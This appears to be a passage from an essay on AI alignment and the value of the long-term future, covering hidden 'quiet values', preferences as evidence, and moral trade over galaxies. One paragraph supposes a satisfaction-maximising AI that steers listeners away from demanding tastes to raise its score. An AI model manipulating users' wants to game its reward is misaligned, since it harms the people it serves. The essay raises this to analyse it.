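Designers could try to avoid both mistakes by having the AI learn what people want from what they choose, but people have always chosen under pressure, so their choices may not reveal everything they value. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) uses "post-instrumentality" for a condition in which advanced AI has made human labour obsolete and meeting practical needs no longer depends on people's efforts. He told Clearer Thinking that "quiet values" might then become visible, such as honouring one's ancestors, keeping up a tradition, or giving one's life a beautiful shape. He compares them to stars, which are in the sky all day but visible only after sunset.

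The spending model also shows why an AI could miss such values. An agent that spends x on ordinary wants and y on a quiet value gets a total value of

(1 − e^(−x)) + w × ln(1 + y),

where w is the weight of the quiet value. The agent spends nothing on y until its budget exceeds ln(1/w).

| Weight of the quiet value (w) | Budget at which spending on it begins | Share spent on it with 5 units | Share spent on it with 1,000,000 units |
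|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 34% | 99.998% |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 0% | 99.998% |
| 0.000001 | 13.8 | 0% | 99.997% |
| 0 | never | 0% | 0% |

An AI that watched people with 5 units could not tell the last three rows apart. In one of those rows, people would never care about the quiet value, but in the other two they would eventually spend almost everything on it.

Asking people what they want would only partly help, because people are poor at imagining what they would do with enormous wealth. Their wants also adapt to what they can get, so someone who has never had the chance to study may sincerely say she doesn't want to.

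Even very poor people sing, tell stories and decorate their homes, so scarcity doesn't hide aesthetic interests altogether. It probably hides most thoroughly the interests that need years of free time, like advanced mathematics, and interests in things nobody has invented yet. Hidden wants may also be unattractive. Bostrom's examples are gentle, but the same reasoning applies to a faint wish for revenge, or for a higher rank than one's neighbours, that a person has never been rich enough to act on.

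Bostrom also thinks it would be appropriate for people to become more sensitive to quiet values, as pupils widen in the dark. This goes beyond the model, in which w stays the same and people only get richer. An AI with complete knowledge of people's present values could predict what they would want later if they only got richer, but that knowledge would not be enough if w changed.

### Preferences as evidence

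*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that designers should not make people's preferences the target at all, partly because of this kind of change. The paper treats preferences as useful evidence of what people value, but argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and from concepts such as beauty, humour and health.

A preference ranks two options without giving the reason for the ranking. Someone might choose one film over another because it is funnier or because it is shorter, and an AI needs that reason to recommend a third. Reasons matter especially for open-ended interests, because the objects of those interests are often new. Last week's choice of bread is a fairly good guide to this week's, but a list of the theorems a mathematician has enjoyed is little help in predicting the next one she will enjoy unless the AI also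 represents what she liked about them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by each of her values separately, weighs the values against one another as far as she can, and then decides. Someone choosing between a concert and a lecture might rate the concert higher for beauty and the lecture higher for understanding, and have no view about which is better overall. An AI that represents her values by a single number for each option has to rank the two anyway, and it might then steer her towards the lecture based on a preference she doesn't have.

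An AI can easily accommodate some changes in preference. If a person would like opera once she knew more about it, the AI can aim at what she would want if she were better informed. But people also change their values deliberately, for example by practising an art to appreciate it more, and sometimes their values drift. In these cases the later preferences may be no better informed than the earlier ones, so the AI can't choose between them on that basis.

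An AI that maximises people's satisfaction could also have a reason to influence what they come to want. Suppose it scores 10 points whenever it satisfies a request for familiar pop songs, but an average of 6 for helping someone understand difficult modern music, because it fails more often. It would then score more by discouraging listeners from developing the harder taste. Such an AI would do best with people whose wants are easy to satisfy, and it could make human values satiable by training people out of the open-ended ones.

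As a technical remedy, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose giving the AI preferences only between outcomes that involve the same series of requests. The AI would try to do well at whatever the listener asked for, but would not prefer that she ask for pop over something else. They did not know how to build this into AI systems at scale.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose more broadly that a general-purpose AI should follow an ideal of good assistance. A good assistant admits when it is unsure what someone wants, accepts that some choices have no best answer, and lets a person's values grow through exploration and reflection without manipulating her. This ideal suits open-ended values better than a fixed list does, but it leaves other people to make the hardest judgment, which is deciding what influences count as manipulation. An assistant can't solve this problem by staying silent, because a listener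 who never hears of an unfamiliar kind of music can't come to love it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise that manipulation is hard to distinguish from acceptable influence, and they think society should decide collectively what good assistance requires.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character the company wants its Claude models to have, leaves some room for values to develop. It defines "good values" as genuine care and ethical motivation, combined with the practical wisdom to apply them, rather than as a fixed set of correct values. Its aim that the models be broadly safe includes not undermining people's ability to oversee AI "during the current phase of development", so that aim is tied to a particular period. Anthropic also calls the document "no doubt flawed in many ways". However, the document only states Anthropic's intentions and provides no evidence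 of how a model would treat a person whose tastes were changing.

### A wonderful future that may be far from the best

Even an excellent assistant could help people build a future that falls far short of what they could have had. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live free, peaceful and very happy lives on Earth or beyond it. Science continues to advance, nature recovers, and animals hardly suffer. Most people would be delighted with this future, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think it may achieve only a tiny part of what is possible.

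They measure the value of a future by comparing it with gambles. A future that goes as well as humanity could realistically hope for has a value of 1, and extinction has a value of 0. A future is worth less than 0.5 if a 50-50 gamble between the best future and extinction would be better than getting that future for certain. They call futures above 0.5 "mostly great" and futures above 0.9 "eutopia".

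On linear views, mostly-great futures are very hard to reach. About 20 billion galaxies are within humanity's reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the value of the best possible future. Moorhouse and MacAskill also expect the best uses of resources to be far better than typical ones, so people would have to use the galaxies in almost exactly the right way. They cite a survey in which over half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense, but this is rather thin evidence about how best to use a galaxy's resources.

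They also suggest that different kinds of value may multiply. Suppose a future gets a score between 0 and 1 for each of happiness, freedom, variety, knowledge and beauty. A future that scores 0.9 on the first four and 0.1 on beauty has an average score of 0.74, but the product of its scores is about 0.07. If all five scores are random, only one future in a thousand has a product above about 0.48, and only about 1.5% have a product above 0.24. If values do multiply, an AI that left beauty off its list would be making a disastrous mistake.

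This result depends heavily on the decision to multiply, and there is some evidence against multiplying. The needs in Tay and Diener's survey seemed to matter almost independently of one another, which is more like addition. But the survey was about individual lives today, so the value of a whole civilisation could still be multiplicative.

### Why an upper limit does not make it easy

On linear views, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia confined to the solar system. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge this alarming implication. The natural response is to put an upper limit on value, but the consequences depend on what the limit applies to.

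If satiation applies to the value of the whole universe, it may make no practical difference. The universe is probably so large, with so many civilisations elsewhere, that humanity can change its total value only slightly, and a curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. Suppose the value of the universe is T/(T + 1,000,000), where T is the amount of flourishing in it and one unit is the most humanity could ever add. If other civilisations already provide a million units, adding half a unit is worth 50.00001% as much as adding a whole one, so humanity should act as if value were linear.

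This assumes that the curve bends slowly compared with what humanity could add. With the bounded curve 1 − e^(−T/K), what exists elsewhere doesn't affect which gambles are worth taking, just as money in the bank didn't affect the choices of Thornley and MacAskill's cautious AI. Such values are linear in practice only if K is large. K probably would be large, because if it were small, the rest of the universe would already have brought the total so near its ceiling that nothing people did could matter much.

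The limit could instead apply to the difference humanity makes, whatever happens elsewhere. Suppose flourishing in n star systems is worth 1 − e^(−n). A common-sense utopia in one star system is then worth about 0.63, which counts as mostly great. The future will probably also contain bad things. We can either apply the curve to the good and the bad separately and then subtract the bad from the good, or subtract first and then apply the curve.

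| Future | Curve applied separately | Subtraction first |
|---|---|---|
| One good star system | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 10^20 star systems, all good except one equally bad one | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| A million good galaxies, a million equally bad ones, and one good star system | 0.00 | 0.63 |

Moorhouse and MacAskill find it more natural to value goods and bads separately, but doing so makes a nearly perfect civilisation worse than a single happy solar system, so only a future with almost no suffering can be mostly great. Subtracting bads from goods first makes great futures easy to reach, but then adding one good star system can turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one, however much misery that future contains. They conclude that few plausible views make eutopia easy to reach.

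A defender of the separate method could reduce the penalty for the one bad system. But to make the penalty negligible, she would have to claim that a star system full of misery is trivial compared with one full of happiness, which is hard to believe.

A better objection is that most people would presumably refuse to gamble a common-sense utopia on a coin toss between extinction and something better, however good the prize, which would suggest that value has a ceiling. Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that their conclusion is counterintuitive, but they think the views that fit the intuition have worse problems. It is also unclear what the refusal shows, because people may be thinking of the billions who would die if the toss went badly rather than comparing how good the two futures would be. Anyone who thinks it shows a ceiling still has to choose one of the two columns.

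An AI might not know which view is right. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, an AI gives equal credence to three views: an unbounded view, on which common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001, and two bounded views, on which it is worth 0.8. The average is 0.53, so the AI would prefer common-sense utopia to a 50% chance of the best possible future, which this method values at 1 on every view. But around the 1920s, astronomers realised that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this method, that discovery would have cut the influence of the unbounded view by a factor of a billion, which seems absurd. Moorhouse and MacAskill lean towards methods that give unbounded views more influence, but some of these methods favour a safe plan and others a risky one.

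### When a second copy adds nothing

Beauty and knowledge do not clearly belong to either group. On a linear view, each parcel of resources contributes value separately, so an exact copy of a string quartet performance in another galaxy is worth as much as the original. Many people would deny this about art and discovery. They would say that proving a theorem adds little to the world if someone else has already proved it.

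Someone who values variety in this way may need little. A theorem needs to be proved only once, and the proof takes up no more room if 20 billion galaxies share it. But such a person could lose a lot from an AI that maximises happiness. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention a future consisting almost entirely of identical lives, each as good as possible. Someone who adds up happiness would value 20 billion galaxies of these copies 20 billion times as much as one galaxy, while someone for whom copies add nothing would value them about as much as a single life.

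Variety also has to be measured over some scope. If the scope is the whole universe, mathematicians elsewhere have presumably found Pythagoras's theorem, and human mathematics adds only what none of them will ever discover. Poems are harder to duplicate because they depend on particular languages and histories, but if the universe is infinite, even *Hamlet* may have copies somewhere. People who think their own discoveries matter anyway must be counting what humanity achieves or what each person achieves. If each person's understanding of a proof counts separately, the value placed on knowledge is again linear in the number of people who understand it.

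It can also be hard to say what counts as a copy. Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that a thing's aesthetic significance often depends on who made it and why. His interviewer had given the example of a wedding speech, which may disappoint the couple if an AI wrote it, however good it is. So an AI that tried to serve people's love of art by producing every possible poem might give them very little of what they wanted, which was partly to write poems for each other.

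### Dividing the galaxies

Designers don't have to decide which of these people is right if all of them can get nearly everything they want. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* explores this possibility through moral trade. In a moral trade, at least one side makes an exchange because it expects that doing so will make the world better. For instance, if Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, he can agree to recycle if she stops littering, and both will think the world has improved.

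The galaxies allow a much larger trade. People with common-sense values could turn the Milky Way into their utopia, and people who want as much total happiness as possible could have all the other galaxies. The table shows what percentage of its best outcome each group (A and B) can expect.

| Values | Coin toss for everything | Equal split | Milky Way to A, the rest to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bounded, B linear | A 50%, B 50% | A nearly 100%, B 50% | A nearly 100%, B 99.999999995% |
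| Both linear, with different aims | A 50%, B 50% | A 50%, B 50% | A 0.000000005%, B 99.999999995% |

If the alternative is a fight that either side could win, the first row is an excellent deal for both. If they would otherwise split the galaxies equally, A is satisfied and gains nothing by giving up ten billion of them, so B has to offer something else that A still wants. The Forethought essay points out that groups may differ in which places they care about and how soon they want things. B could therefore offer A its own share of the solar system, or of the wealth that people can use this century, and A would lose almost nothing by accepting.

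The bargain also allows for values that are still developing. If people in the Milky Way later come to care about art forms nobody has yet imagined, they will have a whole galaxy to pursue them in. They would regret the bargain only if their new interests were linear in resources, or if they wanted something that existed only in the galaxies they gave away.

### Where the bargain breaks down

Two groups with linear values gain nothing from dividing the galaxies differently, as the second row of the table shows. They can both do better than an even split only if there is a use of resources that each group considers more than half as good as its favourite use. For example, if one group cares only about bliss and the other only about wisdom, each might consider a society of blissful and wise beings 70% as good as its favourite. Both groups would then get 70% instead of 50%. But such a compromise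 is unlikely to exist if each group's favourite use is very specific and, by that group's values, far better than the alternatives.

Similar values can make compromise harder. If two people both think worship is supremely important but believe in different gods, no single act of worship satisfies both. Either of them could more easily make a deal with an environmentalist.

Some linear values are aesthetic. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention environmentalist views on which most of the reachable universe should remain an untouched nature reserve. Someone who values this in proportion to the number of galaxies left alone needs no equipment or labour, but she needs the same galaxies as people who want to fill them with happy lives.

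If the correct moral view is linear, its share of resources before any trade is therefore crucial. The Forethought essay offers a rough guess that altruists would be about ten times as common among people with linear values as among people in general. So if one person in a thousand is an altruist, altruists would make up about 1% of those with linear values. If they all agreed on the correct view and got a proportional share, that view would achieve about 1% of what it could. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of its potential, but the arguments about agreement and trade raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%.

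Positional wants also prevent the bargain, but for a different reason. Someone who wants bigger works of art than her rival's will not accept one galaxy while the rival takes 20 billion, even if one galaxy is more than she could ever use.

Threats could do more damage than any of this. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he hands over some of his resources. Suppose that a unit of resources spent on carrying out threats does k times as much harm as an ordinary unit does good. Threats then cancel all the good in the future if carrying them out uses a fraction 1/(1 + k) of its resources. That fraction is half if k is 1, and 1% if k is 99. Even if nobody carries out a threat, people who refuse to make threats may lose most of what they have to people who make them.

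Trade also requires that the groups exist and have something to bargain with. If a few people hold all the power, many views will have nobody to negotiate for them. A majority could also ban something it finds distasteful but a minority values enormously, even in galaxies the majority never intends to visit. Preventing such bans would mean letting each group do as it likes with its own galaxies, which conflicts with restricting what some groups do there to prevent threats. The Forethought essay suggests that superintelligent AI could make contracts unbreakable, but leaves open whether groups with such different values would all agree to a legal system that reliably prevented threats.
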